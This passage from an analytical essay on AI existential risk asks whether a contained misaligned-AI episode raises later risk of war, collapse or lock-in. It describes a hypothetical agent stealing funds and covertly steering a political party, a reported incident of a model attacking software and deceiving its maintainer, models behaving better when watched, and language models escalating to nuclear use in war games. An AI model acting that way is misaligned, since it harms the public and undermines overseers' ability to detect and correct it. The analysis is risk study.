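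Bob's case still falls under Carlsmith's argument even though he consented, because the systems gain power in ways their designers didn't intend and most of humanity never agreed to it. If all of this happened by 2070, the case could satisfy premises 4 and 5 without any sudden takeover.

If a criminal had ordered the logistics agent to steal the money, the trillion-dollar theft could start the same war, but it would belong under misuse. Carlsmith requires power-seeking that is unintended and happens "because of problems with their objectives". The agent's designers wouldn't have intended the theft, but its user would have, so the 2021 wording leaves some doubt about this case. Carlsmith's 2025 definition of "going rogue" clearly excludes it because the user intended the theft.

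### How other authors draw the lines

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, divides risks into four categories: misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. A system that knowingly acts against its developer's intentions is misaligned, while one that doesn't realize it is causing harm has made a mistake. The paper groups risks by what would help to prevent them, and acknowledges that real cases will often be mixtures. For instance, a misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help it steal a copy of itself.

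Zwetsloot and Dafoe count a harm as structural only if changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would not have prevented it. By that definition the logistics war isn't structural, since aligning a single agent would have prevented it. But the other 4 points of war risk would remain even if that agent were aligned, and their perspective is useful for that remaining risk.

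Negligence is also hard to classify. In the discussion of the forum post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, one reader placed catastrophes caused by negligence somewhere between accidents and misuse. Rohin Shah, the lead author of the DeepMind paper, replied that "accident" can still imply blame, as with Boeing's 737 MAX, whereas "structural" suggests that no person or organization was at fault.

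Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish AI-driven risk, where a system's own decisions cause much of the damage, from AI-enabled risk, where a system helps a person do harm. They add sociotechnical risk, which comes from the way people, institutions and machines interact. They say these categories overlap, which seems hard to avoid because every AI system in use operates among people and institutions. The logistics war, for example, is both AI-driven and sociotechnical.

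*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) groups accidents with misuse and treats AI systems that pursue their own goals as a separate pathway. Zwetsloot and Dafoe would class the runaway agent as an accident, but Swoboda and colleagues would not.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, but warns that these categories are not exhaustive and can overlap. It lists loss of control as a malfunction, but notes that someone could also deliberately tell an AI system to escape human control, out of malice or because they think people should have less control over AI.

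The assessment's definition of loss of control doesn't match Carlsmith's premises either. It covers cases where regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". If it is impossible, premise 5 may well be true. If it is extremely costly but people do it anyway, the result is a contained episode. A forecast using this definition would therefore mix takeovers with part of the contained branch. The war after the shutdown has no obvious place in the assessment, since none of its sections on particular risks is about war between states, and its "systemic" risks are those from the widespread use of AI.

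### Three tests on five cases

These sources suggest three ways to classify a catastrophe: by whose goal drove the harm, by whether the harm would have happened without the AI system's misaligned act, or by where prevention would have worked best. The table applies all three to five invented cases, each ending in an existential catastrophe before 2070. The first four begin with misaligned power-seeking that does more than $1 trillion of damage.

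| Case | Whose goal drove the harm? | Would it have happened without the misaligned act? | Where would prevention have worked best? | In the contained branch? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A country blames a rival for a contained AI system's attack, and they go to war | Nobody's | Probably not | Alignment, or better contact between the rivals | Yes |
| A leader uses the episode to seize lasting power | The leader's | Not if the leader needed the emergency | Courts and limits on emergency powers | Yes |
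| After the episode, a state attacks a rival's AI project and starts a wider war | The attacking state's | Depends on whether it would have attacked anyway | Treaties and inspections | Yes |
| An AI system steers a human faction | The AI system's and the faction's | Probably not | Alignment and monitoring | Only if the system doesn't keep its power |
| People gradually lose influence, with no episode | Nobody's in particular | Yes, as there was no such act | Economic and political institutions | No |

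The goal test works worst because it gives almost the same result for the mistaken war and the gradual loss of influence, although only one of them began with a runaway AI system.

Asking where prevention would have worked best is more useful, but the answer depends on what each remedy costs and who pays for it. A constitutional lawyer would strengthen the courts to stop the leader, while an engineer would stop the agent. Both could be right, so this test is better for planning prevention than for assigning a catastrophe to a single category.

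The test of whether the catastrophe would have happened anyway comes closest to what the branch formula needs, because q is the difference an episode makes to the chance of catastrophe. In the case of the attack on the AI project, a state might have attacked without any episode. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) argues that people's expectation of very advanced AI may cause some of the worst disruption, in addition to what the AI itself causes. If a government attacked purely because of that expectation, the catastrophe would be structural, and none of that risk would belong in q.

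The case of the faction shows that this test isn't enough by itself. Suppose the logistics agent secretly funds a political party that promises to abolish port inspections, and the party wins power and cuts the number of inspectors. If the agent ends up permanently running the country, and eventually the world, through politicians who do as it suggests, premise 5 is true and the case belongs to the direct pathway. If engineers remove the agent but the party has already made itself impossible to vote out anywhere, people hold the power and the case belongs in the contained branch. The catastrophe wouldn't have happened without the agent in either case, so a forecaster has to check premises 4 and 5 before asking what difference the episode made.

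Calling the result misuse or structural risk doesn't affect the formula, though a separate forecast of misuse may already include leaders who exploit AI emergencies.

### Gradual disempowerment

The gradual case in the table comes from *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which argues that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they need people. Companies make what workers want because workers have wages to spend, and governments that depend on workers' taxes have a reason to listen to them. If AI systems can do nearly all the work better and more cheaply, those reasons disappear.

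Companies that keep people in charge would lose out to companies that don't. A state funded by taxes on AI profits would have little need to represent its citizens. Firms that profited from automation could spend money to influence laws and public opinion, making the process harder to stop. People might stay rich for a while but lose their say over the economy's direction. In the worst case, they could no longer afford land, energy or food.

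Kulveit and colleagues say that this could happen "without any coordinated power-seeking", and that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent it. If every system did what its owner asked, premise 4 would be false, because no system would seek power in unintended ways, and there would be no contained episode. Premise 3 might be false too, if alignment turned out to be easy. On Carlsmith's figures, worlds where at least one of the first four premises fails together have a probability of 86.5%, so a forecaster who takes gradual disempowerment seriously should estimate it separately instead of fitting it into the 8.1% contained branch.

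Other authors also separate gradual loss of control from misaligned power-seeking. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* describes gradual loss of control as unintentional, involving many agents and no single defining event. Bengio and colleagues distinguish *active* loss of control, where AI systems undermine human control, from *passive* loss of control, where people rely on AI for so many decisions that their own control weakens. Their section on loss of control covers only the active kind, and they discuss something close to the passive kind under systemic risks.

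The line isn't always sharp. If some of the systems had misaligned objectives and quietly gained influence over decades, as Bob's did, the slow process would be misaligned power-seeking. A contained episode also doesn't rule out gradual disempowerment, since both could happen in the same world.

Jedlička doubts that people would give up their influence so passively. He objects that Kulveit and colleagues, like Kasirzadeh, describe feedback that makes things worse but leave out feedback that slows the process, such as protest, organized resistance or a sudden change in public opinion. I think this is a good reason to doubt that the decline would be smooth, but a weaker reason to expect it to be safe, because Jedlička's alternative includes major social conflict. A war over automation would still be outside the contained branch if no misaligned system had done serious damage first.

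### When misuse and misalignment go together

An anonymous academic computer scientist who reviewed Carlsmith's report for Open Philanthropy objected that it neglects correlations between existential catastrophes from misuse and from misaligned AI. The two could easily have common causes. For example, a company that rushes a powerful system to market may fail both to align it and to keep it away from terrorists. The reviewer also suggested that misuse might provide some of the warning shots that lead people to correct their mistakes, in which case an early disaster of one kind could help prevent the other.

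The risks of takeover and misuse may also be negatively correlated. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, because a system that reliably does what people want is also more useful to people who want to do terrible things. They think alignment need not have this effect in principle, and they recommend good governance and AI control methods to limit it. If they are right, the alignment that prevents takeover in some worlds also makes misuse more likely there.

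Correlation between risks affects the total even if each catastrophe is counted in only one category. Suppose a forecaster puts the risk of AI takeover at 5.1% and the risk of a misuse catastrophe at 2%, judging each as though the other couldn't happen. To keep the categories exclusive, the forecaster counts only whichever catastrophe comes first. If the two risks are independent, the total is about 7.0%. If every world heading for a misuse catastrophe is also heading for a takeover, the total is only 5.1%, and if no world is heading for both, it is 7.1%. Compared with independence, strong positive correlation can therefore lower the total by nearly 2 percentage points, while negative correlation can raise it by only about 0.1.

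If each figure already allows for the other catastrophe coming first, the forecaster can add the figures, however correlated the catastrophes are. Sienicki and Sienicki make a similar point about expected losses, which can be added even if the dangers aren't independent, as long as each loss is estimated for a world where the dangers interact.

Correlation can also distort q. Suppose half of possible worlds are careless about AI and half are careful. In careless worlds, the chance of a contained episode is 15% and the chance of a misuse catastrophe is 5%. In careful worlds, both are 1%. Even if the episodes have no effect on misuse, a misuse catastrophe happens in 4.75% of the worlds with an episode and about 2.85% of the worlds without one, because most episodes happen in careless worlds.

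Treating that gap as the effect of an episode would set q almost 2 percentage points too high. On Carlsmith's figures, that would add about 0.15 percentage points to the total, all from catastrophes that the episodes did not contribute to. The right comparison is between a careless world with an episode and the same world without one, and in this example the difference is zero.

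## Whether a contained episode makes later catastrophe more or less likely

Even the sign of q, the existential risk that a contained episode adds, is a matter of judgement. No AI system has yet done a trillion dollars of damage, and nobody can compare the same careless world with and without a contained episode. The evidence comes from past crises between states, exercises in which officials rehearse an AI emergency, and far smaller incidents.

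A contained episode could lead to war, collapse or lock-in only through several further steps. Sienicki and Sienicki insist that each step needs its own argument, since evidence for one doesn't support the others. If one step almost never happens, the route adds little risk however alarming the other steps are, so the least likely step deserves the most attention.

### War by mistake

In the logistics case, a country blames its neighbour for damage that a runaway agent did. This resembles what strategists have long called a *catalytic* nuclear war, in which a third party provokes two nuclear powers into fighting each other. During the Cold War, some Americans imagined China firing missiles from a submarine so that the United States and the Soviet Union would blame and destroy each other. Acton (2020), in *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation*, considers that fear absurd because China had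 nothing to gain from Armageddon. No catalytic nuclear war has happened, and Johnson (2021), in *'Catalytic nuclear war' in the age of artificial intelligence & autonomy*, notes that many people have thought the idea unworkable.

Johnson and Acton both think computer networks have made this kind of war more plausible. Johnson worries mainly about terrorists or governments starting one on purpose, which they can now do without getting a nuclear weapon. Acton thinks one is more likely to start by accident. The logistics agent fits Acton's version because it has nothing to gain from a war.

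His best example is from February 1998, when the United States was preparing to bomb Iraq and discovered that someone had hacked its military networks. According to Richard Clarke, a White House official, the government "assumed" that Baghdad was responsible, but the hackers were teenagers from Canada, Israel and the United States. No bombing followed that month, so the mistake did little harm, but it was the error that the logistics case requires.

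Sometimes a denial is enough to stop a crisis from escalating. The Modern War Institute's *Artificial intelligence autonomy and the risk of catalytic nuclear war* describes a false 2016 news report that Israel had threatened Pakistan with nuclear weapons. Pakistan's defence minister replied on Twitter that Pakistan had nuclear weapons too. Israel's defence ministry then said the story was fictitious.

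The closest thing to a rehearsal of the logistics case is a set of exercises by RAND, an American research organization. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour sessions with 50 participants in total, about a third of them current or former US officials. The participants played the president's senior security advisers and were told that a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and power and water systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. They didn't learn until the second half, set a week later, that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading around the world.

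In every session, the participants' advice depended on whom they suspected. If China was responsible, they saw the attack as an act of war and wanted to act before China could move in places like the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's help to lock down networks quickly, which they could hardly get while also confronting China. Fear of further attacks also pushed them towards more aggressive responses.

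The RAND exercises show that experienced people can blame a rival state for an attack by an AI system, even in a scenario with reports of similar attacks worldwide. The exercises are weaker evidence about what a government would do next, because participants were only advising an imaginary president and also looked for measures that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating compromised data centres. RAND didn't try to estimate how often a real government would choose wrongly.

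The step from suspicion to attack is the most likely to fail. Leaders would have to act on the mistake before anyone corrected it, and Acton thinks their doubts about who was responsible may restrain them. Containment also helps correct the mistake, because engineers can hardly shut down every copy of an AI agent without discovering what it is. So if nobody ever learns the truth, the episode probably wasn't contained.

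But the truth may come too late, or the accusers may not believe it, because a government that had launched the attack would also have good reason to blame a rogue AI. In the logistics case, engineers take five weeks to trace the agent, and both armies are still on alert when they finish.

An episode could also damage the systems that governments use to command nuclear weapons and detect incoming missiles. *Cyber operations and nuclear stability* argues that attacks exploiting trust in data are the most likely to cause escalation. The step most likely to fail in such an attack is gaining access. Lindsay, who studies cyber conflict, stresses how hard it is to get into nuclear command systems remotely.

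Acton describes two ways around that obstacle. Malware can spread by accident from ordinary military networks to nuclear ones, and operators may blame hackers when an old component fails. The second mistake doesn't require any intrusion, and an AI attack elsewhere in the country would make it more likely by frightening operators.

Acton worries that governments afraid of hackers will remove the electronic locks that prevent unauthorized nuclear launches, or allow lower-ranking officers to fire if communications fail. If a contained episode prompted either change, the risk of accidental nuclear war would be higher for as long as the change lasted, which could be long after the crisis.

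### Preventive war over AI

A state might attack a rival's AI project without being mistaken about the facts. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) lists preventive war among five catastrophic risks from AI. If governments believe that AGI will let whoever controls it dominate everyone else, they have a reason to stop their adversaries from getting it, by force if necessary. That reason is stronger if the adversary can't credibly promise not to use AGI to dominate others.

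A contained episode could strengthen this motive by showing how powerful AI systems have become. It would also add a new one, since a rival that can't control its own systems is dangerous even if it doesn't plan to dominate anyone.

On the other hand, the episode could make governments less eager to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out the view they oppose as a game between two states. If both hold back, each gets 3 points, and if both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each state then does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. (Only the order of the numbers matters.)

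Suppose an episode convinces both governments that racing is worth 1.5 points less to them than they had thought. A state whose rival holds back now gets 2.5 points by racing and 3 by holding back, so it no longer has a reason to race. If the rival races, the state still does better by racing, with 0.5 points instead of 0. Each state therefore has to trust the other to hold back. An agreement becomes much easier to keep, as long as the episode hasn't destroyed that trust.

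The decision to attack is the step least likely to happen. Someone has to judge that bombing a nuclear-armed country's data centres is safer than leaving them alone, and that the bombing would delay the project for a long time. Attacking a country without nuclear weapons is an easier decision, but the resulting war is much less likely to end civilization.

### Language models in simulated crises

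In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera and colleagues (2024) had each of five language models lead eight imaginary countries for 14 turns. The simulations began with a neutral situation, an invasion or a cyberattack. All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer models play against one another as rival nuclear powers. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95% of the 21 games.

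In the logistics case, humans mobilize and fire, so these results are less frightening than they would be if language models commanded nuclear forces. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that leaders are unlikely to hand over such decisions, because elected leaders would lose office for suggesting it and authoritarian ones don't like to delegate important decisions to anyone. A government that has just spent five weeks fighting a runaway agent would presumably be even less willing.

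Models could still influence a crisis as advisers, for example by helping a general judge who was probably behind an attack. But q depends on how much the episode raises the probability of war, and we can't infer that from a high rate of nuclear use in every game. Rivera and colleagues' design comes closer to measuring it, since some of their simulations start with a cyberattack and others don't. However, most of the models escalated even from the neutral start, so their behaviour may reflect a general tendency to escalate more than a response to the shock. RAND's exercises are better evidence, although they produced no numbers, because the participants were people, some of whom had held the roles they played.

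### Collapse

The war itself could cause a collapse. That route includes all the steps of the war and also requires that the survivors never rebuild.

People could also do the damage themselves while fighting the AI system. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examines three extreme measures the United States might take on its own against a rogue AI that had spread around the world: disabling electronics with nuclear explosions in space, shutting down the global internet, or releasing specialized AI tools to starve or hunt down the rogue system.

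Vermeer finds that none of the three options is likely to be reliable. The nuclear explosions could wreck the power and communications that people need while leaving the AI running, and they would look like a first strike to other nuclear powers. An internet shutdown would disrupt finance, public safety and other essential services, but probably wouldn't be complete. The AI tools are speculative and might get out of control themselves.

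The least likely step is carrying out the measure widely enough to ruin civilization. The internet has no single switch, which makes it harder to stop a rogue AI with a global shutdown but also protects people from the worst effects of trying. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adds that no country could manage a major, deeply embedded incident without either cooperating with others or violating their sovereignty. If a government acted alone, its response could still lead to war.

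A countermeasure that fails, and leaves people helpless while the AI system takes over, adds to the direct pathway instead of q.

Smaller shutdowns are much more likely. Participants in all of RAND's exercises wanted to turn off compromised systems, but they didn't think the US government was good at this and weren't sure which systems to choose. Turning off too many could kill a lot of people. It could also hamper recovery because, as Sienicki and Sienicki note, preventing a catastrophe and recovering from one may require the same institutions and infrastructure. Still, a government can usually restore a power grid it has switched off, which it can't do after a nuclear war.

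### Lock-in

A leader could use the episode to claim emergency powers and never give them up. When the Reichstag burned in February 1933, Hitler's government suspended civil liberties the next day. But Hitler was already chancellor and might well have found another excuse, so the fire shouldn't be blamed for everything that followed. An ambitious leader in the 2040s might also find another excuse if there were no AI disaster.

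A seizure of power becomes an existential catastrophe only if courts, legislatures and soldiers all fail to stop it and no foreign power can reverse it. The last condition is the least likely to be met, because a dictatorship in one country, though a tragedy, doesn't lock in the whole world's future.

AI could remove that obstacle if one government controlled all the most advanced systems. After a trillion-dollar disaster, putting them under a single authority might seem responsible, and it could lower the risk of a takeover by leaving fewer developers to make mistakes. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that whoever controls AGI might gain a permanent *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough to take control of everyone else. They also question whether even the first country to build AGI would get such a lead, and the route seems most likely to fail at this step. In the branch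 formula, centralizing AI could lower d, the probability of premise 5, while raising q.

International limits on AI carry a milder version of this risk. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) considers how countries would know when to relax such limits. More incidents would be a reason to keep them, but an absence of incidents would be only weak evidence that relaxing them was safe. Someone who wanted the limits to stay could also cause incidents deliberately. An agreement that never ends might deprive humanity of much of what AI could offer. But people would still be in charge, and the loss would be permanent only if every later generation declined to change the rules.

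The remaining possibility, which Carlsmith mentions, is that people share power with a misaligned system because removing it would require too great a sacrifice. For this to count toward q, the arrangement has to last and ruin humanity's prospects without leaving nearly everyone powerless. The first condition is the most likely to fail, since Carlsmith doubts that such an arrangement would last. If it ends in a takeover by 2070, the risk belongs in d.

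### Warning shots

The case for a negative q is that people learn from disasters. Carlsmith uses "warning shots" to mean misaligned power-seeking by systems still weak enough for people to correct. He would prefer such failures to happen early, when they are easier to control and there is more time to respond. Besides the recalls, laws and agreements mentioned earlier, he points out that countries have largely avoided human cloning and that nuclear weapons have spread less than he would have predicted in 1950.

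Carlsmith doesn't think this is enough to rely on. Developers may recognize a problem without solving it, and if they penalize a system for lying, it may learn only to avoid lies they would detect. More capable systems can also predict which attempts at power-seeking people will catch. Visible failures might then become rarer, which would look like progress even though nobody had fixed the systems' objectives. Even a clear warning may not stop developers who expect large profits or tolerate more risk. Carlsmith compares this to climate change, which remains unsolved although scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896.

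Other writers doubt that people will recognize the warning at all. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* argues that a disaster works as a warning only for people who already understand what it means. In the logistics case, officials who think they have survived an enemy attack will buy more missiles. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* adds that a degraded information environment may leave society less able to recognize warnings than it used to be.

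There is more hope of averting a later catastrophe if somebody has already prepared a response when the contained episode happens. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* points out that crises give governments a chance to adopt new policies, and that governments tend to choose whatever is ready and seems easy. It also warns that public anger may lead to spending on society's resilience instead of on preventing the next AI failure.

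A contained episode may lower q more if it leads to better resilience than if it leads to a ban on dangerous AI systems. A ban mainly prevents takeovers, so its benefit belongs in d. Backup power, stronger networks and faster ways to identify an attacker would also help against terrorists, hostile states and solar storms, which would lower q. Someone worried only about takeover could reasonably call spending on these measures a distraction.

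The Cuban missile crisis is a similar precedent from relations between states. Afterward, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline, which Acton describes as a modest first step in a process that eventually led to inspections of each other's nuclear forces. The crisis brought the two countries close to war and then helped make later wars less likely. But they knew exactly who their adversary was and why they had nearly fought, while governments may disagree about both after an AI episode.

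### Responses to real incidents

The incidents of 2025 and 2026 provide some evidence about how people respond, though only to small failures. In July 2026, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, an Anthropic model attacked a real software project and tried to deceive the project's maintainer. According to the institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), no harm resulted. In its own published assessment, Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

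When the institute replayed the scenario, newer Anthropic models attacked less often, and their outputs more often mentioned being tested. Anthropic may have improved the models, or the results could be an early sign of the pattern Carlsmith fears, in which systems behave better because they expect to be watched.

OpenAI gave up more in response to a different problem. In September 2026 it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release the following month, because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026). It released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, soon afterward, in November.

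Governments have been slower. In RAND's *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, 24 US experts rated 11 kinds of legal and policy measures in early 2025. They weren't very hopeful about most and became more sceptical over three rounds. RAND concluded that comprehensive federal action was unlikely in the near term. However, the experts were judging the politics of early 2025, which a trillion-dollar disaster could quickly change.

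Europe has gone further without waiting for a disaster. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) describes a code of practice under the EU's AI Act that requires signatories to identify and reduce serious risks, including loss of control, and to report incidents. But the paper says nobody had previously used real cases to test criteria for escalating AI incidents. Regulators also disagree on whether a near miss counts as an incident, whereas international aviation rules require investigators to study near misses without assigning blame.

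Incident counts don't help much either. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* cites a database that recorded 370 AI incidents in 2025, 211 of them caused by malicious actors. More than half therefore involved misuse, and the figures don't show how many of the others involved a system seeking power.

None of these events caused close to $1 trillion in damage. OpenAI caught its model's problems before release, and the institute knew whose model had attacked the software project, so no government had reason to suspect another. The incidents are some evidence that laboratories will investigate a failure and delay a product when the cost is modest, but they can't show whether a government would stay calm if its ports were closed for five weeks.

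### The sign of q for each route

A contained episode probably raises the risk of war between states right away and reduces it over the following years. Suppose the episode makes the risk m times its usual level for one year, and reforms then keep it 20% below its usual level for the next 25 years. The episode adds m − 1 ordinary years' worth of risk, and the reforms remove 25 × 0.2 = 5 years' worth, so the episode raises the overall risk only if m is above 6. If governments lose interest after five years, the reforms remove only one year's worth, and the episode raises the overall risk if m is above 2.

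A year in which two nuclear-armed countries are on alert could easily be more than six times as dangerous as usual. An increase that large is much less likely after an equally expensive fraud that no government mistakes for an attack. The contained branch includes both kinds of episode, so contained episodes could raise the risk of war on average even if most of them lowered it slightly.

These are the likely signs for all the routes:

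| Route | Likely sign of q | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| War after a mistaken accusation | Positive | Fast attribution, or a hotline that lasts for decades |
| War through damaged communications | Slightly positive | Governments keep launch safeguards in place and repair weak systems |
| Preventive war over AI | Unclear | Whether the episode leads to an agreement or destroys trust |
| Collapse through war | Same as for war | Better preparation for recovery |
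| Collapse through countermeasures | Slightly positive | Spending on backups that also protects against other disasters |
| Lock-in through emergency powers | Positive | Strong courts and rival states |
| Lock-in through central control of AI | Positive, while d may fall | Shared control and a way to end the arrangement |
| Lock-in through a settlement with an AI system | Slightly positive | Very little, since the comparison world has no such settlement |

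Positive values of q are more common partly because the benefit of preventing takeovers counts toward d. A forecaster can therefore believe that a contained episode would make humanity safer overall and still give q a positive value.

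## How often war, collapse or lock-in would be permanent

A contained episode adds to existential risk only if the harm that follows it never ends. A nuclear war could kill 2 billion people and still not be an existential catastrophe, because 6 billion would survive and their descendants might build a civilization as good as today's.

The damage is permanent only if everyone dies, the survivors never rebuild, or they rebuild under a terrible order that lasts forever. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that recovery need not bring back today's institutions or technologies. Survivors who farmed by hand for 500 years and then industrialized in some new way would have recovered. Avoiding one of these outcomes doesn't mean avoiding the others, and most published figures cover only extinction.

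### Extinction through war

Most wars are small, but a few are far larger. A standard database lists 95 wars between states since 1816, with a median of 8,000 battle deaths and an average of 334,000. The political scientist Bear Braumoeller fitted a statistical model to these data. In 80,000 Hours' *Great power conflict*, Stephen Clare writes that the model gives any one war at least a 1 in 3,300 chance of causing human extinction. Over 50 wars, roughly a century's worth, that adds up to about 1.5%.

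The result depends on how quickly wars become rarer as they get larger. Clare says a war that kills 800 million people is probably about three times as likely as one that kills 8 billion. If every tenfold increase in size made a war three times rarer, about one in 19 wars at least as large as the Second World War, which had almost 17 million battle deaths, would kill everyone.

That is hard to believe, because an extinction-level war would be more than 100 times larger than any in the data, and Clare notes that leaders would have strong incentives to stop before then. The model also has faults that bias its estimate downward, since it includes wars fought with cannons and horses and leaves out civilian deaths. On balance, he thinks 1.5% is too high. *How bad could a war get?* (Clare and Martin, 2022) found no strong technological reason to think that the distribution of war sizes extends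 to extinction.

Clare's other approach is to add up the risks from different weapons. He starts with an estimate of 0.01% for existential risk from nuclear weapons over the next 100 years and guesses that half of it comes from major conflicts. He then assumes that biological weapons, AI, future weapons and conventional war each contribute about as much, so his total of 0.025% is his guess for nuclear weapons multiplied by five.

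Clare's final estimate of the chance of an extinction-level war this century is 0.025% to 1%. He doubles it to 0.05–2% to include other lasting damage to humanity's prospects. He also puts the chance of a major great-power war by 2100 at 45%. Dividing the doubled range by 45% gives a 0.1–4.4% chance of extinction or other lasting damage if such a war happens. Clare doesn't publish this figure, and the calculation assumes that nearly all the danger comes from wars between great powers.

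### Nuclear war

The figures for nuclear war are lower on average because many nuclear wars would be limited. 80,000 Hours' *Nuclear weapons* puts the chance of a nuclear war in the next 100 years at 20–50% and the total existential risk from nuclear war over that period at about 0.01%, which implies that between 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 2,000 nuclear wars would be existential. Using Ord's estimate of 0.1% for the same risk, the range would be 1 in 500 to 1 in 200.

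An average like this includes a war that ends after one warhead. For a larger war, the best evidence is the 2022 forecasting tournament. Dividing its forecast for near-extinction from nuclear weapons by its forecast for the deaths of more than 10% of humanity gives a rough chance that a nuclear catastrophe becomes an extinction. The medians for 2100, as the Forecasting Research Institute reports them, are:

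| Group | Catastrophe | Fewer than 5,000 survivors | Second divided by first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 4% | 0.074% | 1.9% |
| Nuclear experts | 8% | 0.55% | 6.9% |
| General existential-risk experts | 7.24% | 0.7% | 9.7% |

These are ratios of group medians, so they may not match any individual forecaster's view. There were also only 13 nuclear experts. The ratios grow with time, and for 2030 the superforecasters' ratio was only 0.2%. The superforecasters may have expected later wars to be deadlier, although part of the increase could reflect the time survivors would take to die out.

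*Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives the tournament experts' medians for all causes as 20% for catastrophe and 6% for extinction, a ratio of 30%. It would be a mistake to use these figures for a war, because they include AI, and an AI system that has defeated humanity could go on killing people, which a nuclear missile can't do.

Nuclear winter, in which soot from burning cities blocks sunlight and crops fail, was a major source of disagreement in the tournament. Forecasters pointed out that a great-power war would probably hit the Northern Hemisphere harder than the Southern, and that some people live on islands or in Arctic regions that nobody would bother to attack.

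Climate researchers have studied a case quite close to the logistics war. In their scenario, India and Pakistan fire 100 warheads of 15 kilotons each. Alan Robock, Brian Toon and their colleagues projected cooling of 1–2°C for three to ten years, while a team led by Jon Reisner at Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, projected at most half a degree. 80,000 Hours thinks both sides make plausible criticisms of each other and that each side's funders may have reasons to prefer its conclusion. Even with the greater cooling, the resulting famine could kill a great many people but would be far from killing everyone.

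A war between larger powers could be much worse, especially later in the century. The world has about 12,000 warheads now, down from roughly 70,000 in 1986, but China is expanding its arsenal and others may follow. One commenter on *Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated* considers Ord's nuclear extinction estimate too high but adds that an all-out war would make it far more likely that a state releases a hidden arsenal of biological weapons. The extinction risk from the whole war could therefore be higher than the risk from the nuclear explosions alone.

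In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Vermeer argues that firing every existing nuclear warhead would probably still leave survivors who could repopulate the world. He thinks a combination of engineered pathogens could come closer to killing everyone, but someone would still have to reach the communities that isolated themselves. His project excluded societal collapse as too mild an outcome. Collapse is harder to exclude when estimating q, because a collapse from which survivors never rebuild also counts.

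### Survival after collapse

In *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would cause human extinction?*, Luisa Rodriguez (2020) asks whether those survivors would die out within about a generation. She considers three disasters, and in each case supposes that food, water, power and government have failed worldwide.

- If half of humanity dies but buildings and the climate are unharmed, she finds extinction "exceedingly unlikely".
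- If 90% die, with severe damage to infrastructure and something like a nuclear winter, it is "very unlikely".
- If 99.99% die, leaving about 800,000 people with both problems, it is "fairly unlikely".

She thinks extinction becomes more likely than not only when the number of survivors falls somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000.

She first argues that food stocks and other leftover supplies could keep a smaller population alive for between a year and a decade while people learned to farm, fish or find water. Many wouldn't have to learn to farm, because between 1 and 2 billion people are already subsistence farmers. But people don't always learn in time. The Franklin expedition left more than 100 well-equipped men stranded in the Arctic, where they slowly died because they couldn't hunt as the local Inuit did.

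The other main reason is that survivors would be scattered. Suppose 8 million people live in 800 separate groups of 10,000, and each group has a 99% chance of dying out. If their fates are independent, the chance that every group dies out is 0.99^800, or about 1 in 3,000. With 80 groups of 100,000, the chance rises to 45%, but Rodriguez doesn't find it plausible that groups that large would each have a 99% chance of dying out.

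The independence assumption matters a great deal. If there is a 5% chance that a single shock, such as a new pathogen spread by travellers, kills every group, then extinction is at least 5% likely however many groups there are. Rodriguez acknowledges that correlation would make her calculation too optimistic, but she argues that no disaster is likely to affect the whole world equally, and that a nuclear winter might spare some farmland in the Southern Hemisphere.

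### Whether the survivors would rebuild

Rodriguez's article leaves out permanent stagnation and lasting dystopia, so it can't by itself show that a collapse would be temporary. Little other research exists. 80,000 Hours notes in its introduction to *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* that governments have little incentive to plan for a future in which their countries probably no longer exist.

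Ord has said that for several estimates in his book, including the one for nuclear war, he roughly assumed that a collapse of civilization was about ten times as likely as direct extinction, with a 90% chance of recovery. An unrecovered collapse is then about as likely as direct extinction, so including it roughly doubles the risk. A forecaster who uses only extinction figures for q would miss about half of the risk Ord counts.

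The case for recovery is that survivors would have books, tools, domesticated crops and cities full of refined metal, and would know that electricity and vaccines are possible. Ord thinks rebuilding would be easier and faster the second time. Clare also guesses that humanity would eventually restore industrial civilization, though he isn't sure. He notes that people would be vulnerable to other disasters in the meantime.

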